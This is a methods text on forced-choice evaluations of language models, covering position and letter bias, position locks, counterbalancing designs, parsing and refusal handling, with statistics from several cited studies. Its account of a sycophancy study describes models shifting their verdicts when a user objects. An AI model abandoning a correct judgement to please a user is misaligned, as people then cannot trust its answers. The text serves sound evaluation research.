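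A trial run should therefore include a few questions with obvious answers, in the same format and the same cells as the real items. For the portfolio study, these could be pairs where one portfolio has both the higher return and the lower risk. If a model answers these by position, its apparent indifference on the real items is not evidence about its preferences.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) compared formats on a larger scale. Eleven models judged whether a narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. A scripted user then objected in one sentence, and the model answered again in one of three formats: a free reply ending in a verdict, a yes or no, or a letter. A control run left out the objection.

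In the yes/no format, some prompts asked whether the action was wrong and others whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of these, so the bias is

P(yes to "wrong?") + P(yes to "acceptable?") − 1.

When the user did not object, the bias towards "yes" or "no" was within 6.6 percentage points of zero for every model tested. When the user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict, the bias of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 26.4 points towards "no". Subtracting the bias measured without an objection from the results with one would have corrected for the wrong amount, so each condition needs its own complete set of cells.

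Averaging the two phrasings doesn't always remove such a bias. Suppose a model judges an action wrong with probability 0.05, so it says yes to "wrong?" 5% of the time and to "acceptable?" 95% of the time. A 20-point bias towards "no" lowers the rate of yes answers to "acceptable?" to 75%, but the rate for "wrong?" can only fall to zero. The average rate of "wrong" verdicts rises from 5% to (0 + 0.25)/2 = 12.5%, so the model seems stricter. Huang and Zhang preferred the free reply as their main format for this reason.

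The format also affected how the models ranked by how easily they were swayed. When the user asserted the opposite verdict, the rankings were similar in all three formats, with average rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.93 between pairs of formats. When the user disputed the answer without offering another, the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.63. A ranking from one format may therefore not hold in another, even if both are fully counterbalanced.

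### Sampled replies or token probabilities

Token probabilities are the better choice when the interface provides them and the model replies with the code immediately. A model that reasons first does not begin its answer at a fixed place, so the evaluator usually has to sample complete replies. Kang switched off the reasoning mode of a small Qwen model to read its probabilities, and added two checks that other studies could copy.

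The first limits the probability that falls on anything other than the two codes. In the opening section's example, rescaling gave the cautious portfolio a probability of 0.80 after dropping 0.25 of invalid probability. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.60, if all of that 0.25 stood for bold choices, to 0.85, if it all stood for cautious ones. Kang required the invalid probability to stay below 0.01 for every answer. The largest value was about 2 in 10 million, so rescaling made almost no difference.

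The second check compares the probabilities with real replies. For a few question pairs chosen in advance, Kang sampled 200 answer pairs in each question order, and their frequencies fitted the computed probabilities. A later check on newer software showed that generating many replies in one batch distorted them, while generating them one at a time did not. Kang repeated the comparison one reply at a time and reached the same conclusions.

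Probabilities that pass both checks can still be uninformative about some things. For 17 of the 18 question pairs, more than half of the measured answers had a probability above 0.99 for one option. Kang warns against treating these probabilities as the spread of opinion in a population. They can still measure the direction of a preference, but when one option has a probability above 0.99, 20 sampled replies would most likely all be the same.

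### How many draws per cell

A few identical replies are weak evidence that a model always picks the same option. If all *n* replies pick one option, the other option's probability could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at one-sided 95% confidence. That upper bound is 45% after 5 replies and 26% after 10. Huang and Zhang took 21 first answers per moral question, and 21 identical answers can still leave a bound of 13%. Lowering the bound below 5% takes 59 identical replies.

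This matters for claims about one item, but most evaluations estimate an average over many items, where extra replies per item soon add little precision. Take 100 items with five replies in each of eight cells, and suppose the true probability of choosing X varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.20. The variation between items contributes 0.20/√100 = 0.020 to the standard error of the overall mean, and the randomness of the 4,000 replies contributes at most √(0.25/4,000) ≈ 0.008. Together they give 0.0215. Increasing the replies per cell from five to 20 takes 12,000 more calls and lowers the standard error only to 0.0204. Using those calls on new items would lower it far more (a later section works out how many items a study needs).

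Every cell should get the same number of draws. The reason is easiest to see in the usual remedy for infinite log-odds, which adds half a reply to each count:

estimated log-odds = ln[(picks of X + 0.5) / (picks of Y + 0.5)].

The estimate is ln 41 = 3.71 nats for 20 picks of X out of 20, and ln 11 = 2.40 nats for 5 out of 5. If a model always picks the first option and the evaluator collects 20 replies in cell 1 but only 5 in cell 8, the estimates are +3.71 and −2.40, which average +0.66 nats in favour of X. With 20 replies in both cells, the average is zero.

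The calls should also go out in random order, each in a fresh conversation. When Huang and Zhang sent identical requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash at a different time, one measured effect fell by 29 points, and they had to collect the affected answers again. If such a change happens between the two halves of a reversed pair, the two answers may no longer come from the same model.

### Replies that do not name one option

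Some replies will refuse, name both options or stop before the answer. The evaluator should decide how to treat each kind before the run, because someone who has seen the results can choose the treatment that gives the preferred one. For the portfolio question, the rules might be:

| Reply | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "2", "2." or "I choose 2" | Valid |
| Names one portfolio clearly but gives no digit | Valid, counted separately |
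| "1 or 2", "12" or punctuation only | Unreadable |
| Declines to choose | Refusal |
| Reaches the length limit before answering | Sent again once with a higher limit, in every cell |

Unlike raising the length limit, asking again after a refusal limits the sample to occasions on which the model did not refuse. It fills the cell with valid replies, but the selection is the same as if the evaluator had dropped the refusals.

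A parser, the script that turns replies into choices, needs testing on a hand-read sample from every cell. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* describes two faults that produced no error message. In one, the parser counted replies such as "AB" or a lone full stop as a choice of the first slot. The study had saved raw text only for replies that the parser rejected, so nobody could check how often this happened. Because the options rotated between slots, the fault did not favour any one option. If their order had been fixed, every such reply would have counted towards the option in the first slot.

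In the other, the parser rejected readable answers because it looked for a letter standing alone, and Korean endings attach directly to the letter. Of 416 rejected replies, 146 had named an option. These losses may not be random either. Of 148 replies marked unreadable in one set of questions about social groups, 42 had chosen an option, and 34 of those had chosen the stereotyped one. The Korean study had considered a way of handling unreadable replies that would have counted all 148 as the opposite of the stereotyped choice.

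Truncated replies can be just as unrepresentative. Huang and Zhang recovered 509 of 510 cut-off replies from Claude Opus 5 by doubling the length limit, and 319 of those changed the earlier verdict. Their study measured how often verdicts change, and leaving these replies out would have removed mostly changed verdicts.

### From letters back to contents

After the parser finds a letter, the script must look up which answer the letter stood for in that cell before averaging. In Kang's question on affirmative action, for example, "favor" was A in the first mapping and B in the second.

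The figures below, which are invented, compare a model that favours "favor" with one that only favours the letter A.

| Model | P(A), first mapping | P(A), second mapping | Mean of the letters | P("favor"), first mapping | P("favor"), second mapping | Mean of the contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers "favor" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prefers A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

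Averaging answers by letter across both option orders makes a model with a real preference appear to have none, and makes a model that only favors a letter appear to have an opinion. Averaging by the content of the chosen option gives the right answer for both models.

Kang weighted the two mappings equally and kept the result for each as a diagnostic. On 8 of the 13 items with letters, at least one of the study's two measures of question-order effects differed by more than 0.3 between mappings. Kang calls this an effect of the label, but comparing the mappings can't separate label bias from order bias. The short legend above each question always listed A first, so swapping the letters also swapped the lines the answers were on, which is what the previous section calls a full reversal.

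Averages should also keep their signs until after pooling. If one mapping gives +0.4 and the other −0.4, their mean is zero, but the mean of their absolute values is 0.4. For this reason, Kang takes absolute values only after pooling.

### When missing answers break the balance

Suppose a model has no preference between the two portfolios but picks whichever comes first 80% of the time. The evaluator collects 20 replies in cell 1, where the cautious portfolio comes first, and 20 in cell 8, where the bold one comes first. In cell 8, the model declines ten times because it won't discuss a risky investment that is listed first.

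| Refusals | Cautious picks, cell 1 | Cautious picks, cell 8 | All valid replies pooled | Mean of the two cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Ten in cell 8, unrelated to the choice | 16 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 60% | 50% |
| Ten in cell 8, all replacing bold picks | 16 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 67% | 60% |

In the second row, pooling the replies gives cell 1 twice the weight of cell 8, so the position bias no longer cancels. Calculating a rate for each cell and then averaging the rates fixes this. In the third row, the refusals have changed the rate within cell 8, and reweighting the valid replies cannot recover the missing choices.

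The evaluator can still set limits on how much the refusals could change the result. If all ten refusals in the third row counted as cautious picks, cell 8 would have 14 cautious picks out of 20 and the mean would be 75%. If all ten counted as bold picks, cell 8 would have 4 out of 20 and the mean would be 50%, which is no preference. The data are compatible with any mean in that range. Huang and Zhang calculated such limits wherever the share of invalid replies differed from the control by more than 2 points, and their main yes/no and letter results kept the same direction.

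The two cells differ only in which portfolio fills which slot, so a real difference in refusal rates between them is a response to the contents. It should appear in the results alongside the choices. (The next section returns to refusals, and to reasoning settings, in a study of position-locked models.)

If each cell has only one reply, a missing answer leaves the cell empty, and the simplest solution is to drop the whole item. The Korean study asked 1,506 questions in three arrangements each, so that every option appeared once in each position. Under a rule set before any run, it kept the 1,402 questions with three readable replies and reported the 104 it dropped. Dropping incomplete items restores the balance, but the result then describes only the questions that the model answered readably in every arrangement.

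The same experiment shows that declining to answer can depend on the slot. The questions concerned social groups, and "unknown" was the right choice because the text gave too little information to answer them. The model chose it 92.58% of the time when it came first, 95.36% when it came second and 95.22% when it came third. If an evaluator set the "unknown" answers aside as refusals and studied only the rest, the arrangements with "unknown" first would supply 7.42 answers per hundred questions and those with it second only 4.64, which is the imbalance shown in the table above.

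Differences this small can decide whether a model passes. The study required at least 93% "unknown" answers for a pass. Across ten random arrangements of a larger set of 8,139 questions, the rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, and the model passed in two.

Comparing models is also difficult because each may answer a different set of questions. After safety training, stereotyped answers fell from 17.2% to 6.7% of all readable replies but rose from 86% to 93% of the answers that named a group. Of the 1,397 earlier stereotyped answers, 827 became "unknown", while only 11 "unknown" answers became stereotyped. The share among answers that named a group rose because the training removed an even larger fraction of the few answers that went against the stereotype. An evaluation with many refusals should report both percentages.

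### What to record

With the following records, someone else can recompute the result and trace an error:

- The full text of every prompt as sent, with its item, cell and the content behind each label and code. The Korean study found that a setting described as varying the option layout had actually changed which questions were sampled.
- The model name and version returned by the server, with the date and time of each call. For one of its experiments, the same study could not confirm afterwards which model had replied.
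- Every raw reply, including those that the parser accepted. For token probabilities, the identity and probability of each code token and the probability left over.
- The chat template, temperature, random seeds, reasoning setting and length limit. For models run locally, also the numerical precision, software versions and batch size.
- The parser's code and the rules for refusals, unreadable replies and repeated calls, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them.
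- The number of valid, refused, unreadable and truncated replies in each cell, and each cell's result before averaging.

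## When averaging hides a model that always gives the same letter

The separate cell results matter most when their average is close to 50%. Suppose a model always answers B to the portfolio question, whichever portfolio B stands for. The evaluator asks 20 times with the cautious portfolio as A, then 20 times with the portfolios swapped.

| Model | Cautious picks when cautious is A | Cautious picks when cautious is B | Average | B replies |
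|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 20 of 40 |
| Always answers B | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% | 40 of 40 |

Counterbalancing worked in both rows, since neither average favours a portfolio. But the second model may never have compared the portfolios. Its result even looks more reliable than the random model's, because its replies never vary within a cell and a standard error calculated from that variation is zero, against 0.08 for the random model. Collecting more replies won't reveal the problem, and the result will easily pass a test of whether the preference is negligible.

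A model has a *position lock* when it gives the same letter, or picks the same position, regardless of the content there. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which uses models' choices to infer what they would pay for a feature, found a complete lock in the small Llama 3.2 3B, which always picked the first option. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker order bias, and GPT-4o had little or none.

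Varying the order of the options independently of their labels shows whether a model favors a letter or a position, because a model that always answers B will still choose B when it labels the first option. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports a related check on a Qwen model that chose one image from a small set. With arbitrary two-character codes instead of letters, the model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even spread. The model evidently favored the position.

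### Nine models and 18 dilemmas

Won, Jang and Kim examine this problem in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each setting two values against each other (such as candour against care, or loyalty against fairness) with no rule that forces an answer. Nine models from five developers answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with a given option as A and 20 times with it as B.

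Studies of models' values often summarise such data by how far the choices lean to one side, whichever side that is. Won and colleagues call their version *extremity*:

extremity = mean over items of 2 × |P − 0.5|,

where P is the share of replies that choose a given option. It is 1 if the model always makes the same choice on every item and 0 if every item splits evenly. A reader would normally take a low value as a sign of a balanced or hesitant model.

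Another reported measure, the lock share, is the fraction of items on which a model's majority letter is the same in both arrangements. On a dilemma about fairness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the fair option in 93% of its replies, changing its letter when the labels changed. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so averaging over the two arrangements gave a P of exactly 0.50.

| Model | Extremity | Items with the same majority letter both ways (of 18) |
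|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

Won and colleagues say that the correlation of −0.986 between the two columns mostly follows from the definitions. Suppose a model answers B *b*₁ times out of 20 in one arrangement and *b*₂ times out of 20 in the other. The item's extremity is then |*b*₁ − *b*₂|/20. If B has the majority both times, both counts lie between 11 and 20, so the extremity can't exceed 0.45, whereas it can reach 1 if the majority letter changes. Both columns summarise the same pair of counts, so a strong negative correlation was close to guaranteed, and a significance test against zero would be meaningless.

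The overall average extremities of 0.34 for Opus 4.8 and 0.48 for Sonnet 5 obscure the definite choices both Claude models made on some dilemmas. Opus 4.8 had an extremity of 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven. Sonnet 5 had 0.09 on its nine locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the other nine. Sorting the dilemmas by their results accounts for only a small part of these gaps, since a model choosing at random would show about 0.06 on its "locked" dilemmas and 0.16 on the rest.

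DeepSeek's 0.06 is also suspiciously low. Even an indifferent model rarely splits 40 replies exactly 20 to 20, and chance alone produces an average extremity of 0.125. Over 18 items, DeepSeek's figure is about 2.7 standard errors below that. A result closer to 50% than random choice would produce is a sign that the model is locked onto one letter, and DeepSeek did answer B in 95% of its replies.

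### The chance floor

A model that picks letters at random will often produce the same majority letter twice, so some items will look locked when there is no lock. With 20 draws, the probability of an exact tie is

C(20, 10) / 2²⁰ = 184,756 / 1,048,576 = 0.176.

The remaining 0.824 splits equally between the two letters, so each has a majority with probability 0.412. If ties don't count as locked, the same letter has the majority in both arrangements with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339. An indifferent model should therefore show about 6 locked items out of 18, with a standard deviation of 2.

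DeepSeek's 18 of 18 is far beyond this. Opus 4.8 had 11 locked items. Chance produces 11 or more with probability 0.017, so Won and colleagues accept a lock for Opus. Sonnet 5 had 9, and chance produces 9 or more with probability 0.12, so they leave it undetermined. The evidence for Opus is weaker than 0.017 suggests because they looked at nine models. If all nine were indifferent, at least one would reach 11 locked items about 14% of the time.

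Majority letters discard most of the evidence. An 11 to 9 split counts the same as 20 to 0, yet the probability that an indifferent model would give the same letter all 40 times is about 2 in a trillion. Opus's replies to the fairness dilemma are enough to settle the question for that item. Won and colleagues note that an exact test for each item would be more sensitive. A simple version counts the letters over both arrangements. A model without letter or position bias should give each letter about 20 times in 40, *even if it has a strong preference*, because its letter changes when the options are swapped. One letter will appear 27 or more times by chance less than 4% of the time. The test can detect a lean toward one letter even when it is too weak to decide the choice, so the evaluator should also report the size of the lean. Without a correction for the number of tests, testing 18 items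 will produce an average of up to about two false alarms per three studies.

The floor depends on the design. It is 0.50 with five draws per arrangement, where ties are impossible, 0.28 with ten and 0.42 with 100. It also assumes a model that is indifferent on every item. One with strong preferences would almost never show the same majority letter twice by chance, so even a lock share well under 0.339 can include real locks. (With three or more options, the corresponding measure is how often the chosen content changes when the options move, which the next section takes up.)

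### The same model through different access paths

The results for Anthropic's models in the table above came through Claude Code, a command-line program that adds its own instructions to each prompt. DeepSeek's came through an agent program that allowed it little reasoning. Won and colleagues repeated the dilemmas through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), first without and then with reasoning enabled.

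| Model | Original client | API, no reasoning | API, reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | extremity 0.34, lock 0.61 | 0.66, lock 0.39 | 0.64, lock 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48, lock 0.50 | 0.79, lock 0.28 | 0.67, lock 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06, lock 1.00 | no answers | 0.63, lock 0.22 |

DeepSeek returns an empty reply through its API if it has no room to reason, so there is no middle figure. The other two figures rule out neutrality as a stable trait of the model. An auditor would have called it neutral on all 18 dilemmas using the first client, but would have found definite choices on most of them using the last.

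Reasoning is a poor explanation for Opus's rise in extremity. The whole rise, from 0.34 to 0.66, came with the change of client, and reasoning was off both before and after that change. Enabling reasoning then cut the locked items from seven to four and left extremity almost unchanged. Even the drop in locked items is hard to attribute to reasoning, because at the highest effort setting Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 replies, and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas. Counts this small also depend on how ties are treated. Assigning each tie to a letter would have given lock shares of 0.44 and 0.28 for the two API conditions.

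Won and colleagues also varied the effort setting for a later model, Claude Opus 5, using English versions of the dilemmas. Raising it from the lowest to the highest level increased the share of replies with reasoning from none to 21.8%, while extremity stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. They conclude that a lack of reasoning budget doesn't explain the locks. But Opus 5 had at most one locked item at every level, so reasoning had almost no locks to remove. Buchanan and Foster's results are a stronger reason not to rely on reasoning as a fix, because the small models they tested showed larger position effects when they explained themselves first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63 nats.

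The change of client also affected how often Opus refused to answer. It refused 74 of 720 times through the API without reasoning, on the grounds that a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation or that the decision wasn't its to make. It never refused through Claude Code. In a separate run, adding a general set of agent instructions to the API prompt reduced refusals from 85 to none. Instructions of this kind can therefore stop the refusals, but the run doesn't show that Claude Code's own instructions did so.

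Won and colleagues dropped refusals before calculating extremity. Counting each refusal as half a choice for each side would lower the API figure by at most 0.10, to 0.56, so refusals can't account for the rise from 0.34. As the previous section showed, refusals could still reintroduce some position bias if they fell unevenly across the two arrangements.

Refusals can also make an item look locked when it isn't. On one dilemma, Haiku refused or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, saying in one, for example, that it couldn't reduce the choice to A or B. The original parser accepted any A or B anywhere in a reply, and the item appeared locked. When the parser accepted only replies that began with the answer letter, 13 valid answers remained and the lock disappeared.

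### Whether a lock can express indifference

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of whether models' choices fit a consistent set of values, proposes instead that a model with no preference, when forced to choose, expresses its indifference by always giving the same letter. If so, the 50% that counterbalancing produces would be the right answer.

In its best example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It took the money both times when the amount was $10,000, and the car both times when it was $1,000. Those choices depended on what the options contained, so answering A in both orders at $3,000 suggests that the two options were close in value. The study also fitted utilities (numbers for how much the model values each outcome) to many such choices, and these predicted new choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders first.

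That is good evidence that a lock can indicate a weak preference, but much weaker evidence that the model has learned to signal indifference this way. If a model leans towards A by 2 nats, A will be its likelier answer in both orders whenever its preference between the options is smaller than 2 nats, even if it hasn't learned to signal anything. Averaging would improve the predictions in that case too, because the utilities contain no term for order. A preference smaller than the lean also isn't necessarily zero. With a preference of 1.5 nats, a model without letter bias would choose one option 82% of the time, but a model with the 2-nat lean would still look locked.

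Each reading fits a different pattern of results. GPT-4o was locked at one price and followed the contents at neighbouring prices. DeepSeek was locked on all 18 dilemmas, including ones where it made definite choices through another client. An evaluator can tell these patterns apart by raising and lowering the stakes on a locked item, or by including the obvious-answer questions recommended for the trial run. If the model answers those correctly, the evaluator can say that the model's preferences on the locked items are weaker than its lean.

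### Partial locks and averaged probabilities

As an earlier example showed, averaged probabilities understate a preference when the model leans towards one position, and the understatement grows quickly with the lean. We can see this by adding leans of different sizes towards the first option to a content effect of 0.8 nats, which gives 69% on its own.

| Lean towards the first option | X first | X second | Average probability | Average log-odds |
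|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 69.0% | 69.0% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 1 nat | 85.8% | 45.0% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 3 nats | 97.8% | 10.0% | 54% | 0.8 |
| 5 nats | 99.7% | 1.5% | 51% | 0.8 |

At 3 nats, a preference that would give 69% has shrunk to 54%. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for correcting the judgements of models that compare texts, derive the exact shrinkage. If *q* is the probability without bias, *m* the content effect and *b* the lean, both in nats, then

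average − 0.5 = (*q* − 0.5) × (1 − *t*²) / (1 − *u*²*t*²), where *t* = tanh(*b*/2) and *u* = tanh(*m*/2).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With *b* = 3 and *m* = 0.8, *t*² is 0.819 and *u*² is 0.144, so the factor is 0.205 and only about a fifth of the distance from 50% remains.

Shrinkage of this size can reverse a comparison between models. A model with a content effect of 0.8 nats and a lean of 3 nats averages 54%, while one with a content effect of 0.3 nats and no lean averages 57% and would appear to have the stronger preference.

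Averaged probabilities also distort comparisons among several options. Suppose X beats Y by 1 nat, Y beats Z by 1 nat and X beats Z by 2. With a lean of 3 nats, the averages converted back to log-odds are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.54, so the first two no longer add up to the third. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any set of scores once there is a lean, which is a problem for anyone fitting utilities to averaged choices. They add that the averages can still approximate a rescaled version of the true scores, especially when the lean is small.

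Averaging log-odds avoids the shrinkage if the evaluator can measure them precisely enough. Token probabilities of 0.997 and 0.015 are precise enough to recover the 0.8 nats in the last row of the table, but counts of sampled replies usually aren't. If the same model is sampled 20 times in each order, there is about a 70% chance that it chooses X every time X comes first and never when X comes second. Adding half a reply to each count then gives log-odds of +3.71 and −3.71, which average zero. This zero comes from the correction, and any other content effect that produced the same counts would give the same average. The choice of scale also matters when setting the smallest effect worth detecting.

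One way around this is to borrow information from other items. Cai and colleagues give every text a score and every judge a single order effect, and estimate them together. They tested the method on five judges with strong order effects, presenting only 5% of the comparisons in the swapped order. Its agreement with human choices stayed stable, while that of a version that ignored order deteriorated badly. But the method assumes that a judge's order effect is the same for every item, which is a strong assumption. Buchanan and Foster found that Qwen3 8B leaned towards the first option by 0.30 nats on one selection of portfolio pairs and away from it by 0.97 nats on a random selection from the same range. An estimate borrowed from the wrong items could therefore have the wrong sign. If a model gives the same letter on every item, there is no information to borrow, and the evaluator needs token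 probabilities or different questions.

### Dropping the items that position decided

Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* shows how much difference it can make to discard the locked items and analyse only those on which the model chose the same content both times. It reanalyses a 2025 study of "AI-AI bias" by Laurito and colleagues, who found that language models prefer descriptions written by language models to those written by people. Żatuchin asked whether each model also has a special preference for its own writing.

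Each pair of texts appeared in both orders, so a model could choose the model-written text twice, the human text twice, the first-listed text twice, or the second-listed text twice. In the last two cases, position determined the choice. These cases made up between 8% and 84% of the items in the 27 runs with the necessary records, with a median of 40%. Dropping them changed the share of choices for the model-written text by an average of 14.5 percentage points and by as much as 42.4 points.

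The largest reversal was for product descriptions written by Llama 3.1 70B. Llama chose them over human ones in 63% of trials, which was 0.195 below the average for the other models judging the same descriptions. After Żatuchin dropped the locked items, those where position decided the choice, the difference became +0.019. Each locked item adds one choice to each side, or 50%, and this lowered Llama's score more because 72% of the items were locked when Llama was the judge, against an average of 26% for the other models. These figures imply that Llama chose its own text in roughly 96% of its remaining items, and that the other models chose Llama's text in roughly 94% of theirs.

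Mixtral 8x22B showed the reverse, and its apparent preference for its own text fell from +0.121 to +0.002. But over the four comparisons with records, the mean difference barely changed, from −0.026 to −0.025, because the distortions happened to cancel out. Across the complete data, Żatuchin found no reliable preference for a model's own writing. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives the company a commercial interest in the answer.

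Dropping items is a serious problem because those that remain are not a random sample. A model follows the contents when its preference is stronger than its lean toward a letter, so dropping locked items removes the weak preferences. In Buchanan and Foster's results, it would have removed 42% of the questions where the two portfolios were equal in utility and none of those where one portfolio was better in every respect.

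The selection can also hide a real difference. Suppose a model leans towards the first option by 2 nats, always gives its more probable answer, and compares 100 items by each of two writers with a human text.

| Preference for the writer's text | First writer | Second writer |
|---|---|---|
| +3 nats | 70 items | 28 items |
| +1 nat (locked) | 25 items | 70 items |
| −3 nats | 5 items | 2 items |
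| Mean content effect | 2.20 nats | 1.48 nats |
| Share won after dropping locked items | 93% | 93% |

The model clearly prefers the first writer, but dropping the locked items removes all evidence of that preference. A comparison between judges can go wrong in the same way. Llama may have locked more often than the other models because it had a weaker preference for these descriptions over the human ones. If so, part of the −0.195 was real. Or it may have had a stronger lean toward one letter, in which case the +0.019 is closer to the truth. We can't tell which explanation is right from counts of first and second choices, but we could from the log-odds for each order.

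Results on the surviving items can also look much better than the model's overall performance. In one version of the test in *When the Judge Acts*, the Qwen model chose the same image in every order on 46.0% of prompts. Its advantage over random choice was 0.123 on those prompts, compared with 0.047 on all prompts. If the two figures combine as simple averages, its advantage on the other 54% was about −0.02, which is close to zero. The 0.123 figure fairly describes the prompts that the model judged consistently, but anyone relying on the model for all prompts should expect 0.047.

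Won and colleagues recommend reporting the lock share beside every average and treating results from the unlocked items as conditional on that selection. Żatuchin goes further and argues that it is better to record the position chosen in every trial and model the shrinkage than to remove items. Where token probabilities are available, the evaluator can follow that advice by averaging the log-odds over all items. Where only counts are available, the evaluator should report the average over all items, the lock share and the result for the unlocked items together, with the number of items behind each. Locked items then stay in the data, marked as items where the evaluation couldn't measure the strength of the preference.

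## Questions with more than two options, and statistical correction of letter bias

A two-option question has only two orders, and asking it in both fully balances the options' positions. A question with K options has K! orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), which is 24 for four options and 3,628,800 for ten. Running 100 ten-option items in every order would take about 363 million calls, so evaluators use a small set of orders, and which biases cancel depends on which orders they choose.

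In the designs below, the letters stay in place with A on top, so moving an option's content changes both its letter and its position. A *slot* is a letter and its position combined. An evaluator who wants to separate the effects of letter and position can also rotate the letters down the page. With four options, combining four rotations of the contents with four of the letters gives 16 cells, and each content appears once in each combination of position and letter. Crossing every order of the contents with every order of the letters would take 24 × 24 = 576 cells.

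### Choosing the orders

Let W, X, Y and Z be four portfolios, from the most cautious to the boldest. The table lists three sets of four orders, each read from slot A to slot D.

| Rotation | Reversed rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| W X Y Z | Z Y X W | W X Z Y |
| Z W X Y | Y X W Z | X Y W Z |
| Y Z W X | X W Z Y | Y Z X W |
| X Y Z W | W Z Y X | Z W Y X |

*Cyclic rotation* repeatedly moves every option's content down one slot and the last one to the top. Over a full cycle, each content appears once in each slot, so a preference for a slot cancels in the average if it does not depend on the contents. This takes only K calls per item, where K is the number of options.

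But rotation keeps the same neighbours together. X comes directly after W in three of the four orders and never directly after Y or Z. W is above X in three orders but above Z in only one. If a portfolio looks better just below a cautious one, X gets that advantage in most orders, and it shows up in the average as a preference for X.

Rotating a different starting order can therefore give a different average. The K! orders fall into (K − 1)! separate classes, and rotation never leaves the class it starts in (*IJev*, 2026). There are 6 classes for four options and 362,880 for ten. Ok and colleagues measured the effect on four-option exam questions. Of the questions that a model answered the same way in all four rotations, about one in ten got a different answer in another balanced set of four orders.

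Adding the reversed rotations doubles the number of calls to 2K. Every content now comes above every other content in exactly half of the orders. Direct neighbours are still uneven, since X is next to W or Y but never next to Z.

A *Williams square* is a set of orders in which each content appears once in each slot and comes directly after every other content equally often. With K options, it needs K orders if K is even, the same as rotation, and 2K if K is odd. *Ptolemy* (2026), a study of how people use three data-analysis interfaces, used a Williams design with six orders, which are all the possible orders of three conditions. When K is even, the square also contains the reversal of each of its orders (W X Z Y and Y Z X W, for instance), so each content comes above every other content half the time. The square does not balance how far apart two contents are or where in the list an adjacent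 pair appears. In the table, W and Y are never two places apart, and W is directly above X only at the top of the list.

Researchers who study people use these squares to balance the carry-over from one task to the next. A model reads all the options in one prompt, so an option may instead look better or worse depending on which option is next to it. The R package crossdes can generate the square, as *edibble* (2023) describes for a study in which each rater scored ten Japanese compositions.

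*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) used a Williams square to order a list of ten options. Sixteen models interpreted 15 psychotherapy cases, each time choosing a therapeutic framework from the list. Each model interpreted each case 30 times, three times with each of the square's ten orders. Each framework therefore appeared in each position three times and directly followed every other framework three times. Every model received the same orders, so the choice of orders can't explain a difference between two models. The models could combine frameworks and went on to write several hundred words, so this wasn't a strict forced choice. The study's main measure was how much those texts differed. The same 30-run design would also work for a question with one permitted answer.

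Random orders are the easiest to program, but they are balanced only on average. With four random orders of four options, there is a 32% chance that a given option never appears in a given slot. *Maya a1* (2026) first tried six random orders on a 12-option question and got few observations for each slot. It then used 24 orders for each of 270 items, which gave about 540 answers with the correct option in each slot. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses the original order, its reversal and six random orders. Eight orders are enough to show whether an answer changes, but too few to put each of ten options in every slot.

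If an evaluator uses random orders, each item should get its own draw, because an imbalance in a shared set of orders repeats in every item, while imbalances in separate draws tend to average out. For most purposes, it is better to shuffle the option contents once for each item and then run the rotations or the Williams square from that starting order. This balances each item by slot and varies the neighbours between items without extra model calls.

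### Flip rate and positional skew

With more than two options, two quantities describe how a model responds to reordering. The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the chosen content changes between orders. The *positional skew* is how unevenly the answers to those items are spread across the letters, measured as the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A four-option model that always answers A has a flip rate of 1 and a skew of 0.433, the maximum for four options.

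Many studies report only the spread of the letter shares over all answers. Ok and colleagues proved that under balanced orders this spread is exactly the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The proof is short. Suppose a model picks Y in all four rotations. Y appears once under each letter, so the item adds one answer each to A, B, C and D. Items that don't flip therefore give every letter an equal share, 1/K. If FL is the flip rate and *g* is a letter's share of the answers to the flipping items, then that letter's share of all answers is

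*f* = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × *g*.

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

*f* − 1/K = FL × (*g* − 1/K).

Each letter's distance from an equal share is thus FL times its distance among the flipping items alone, and the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor:

spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew.

The result holds for any set of orders in which each content appears in each slot equally often, including a Williams square. It can fail for random orders because an item that never flips may add more answers to one letter than to another. When Ok and colleagues drew four random orders, the two sides typically differed by about a sixth.

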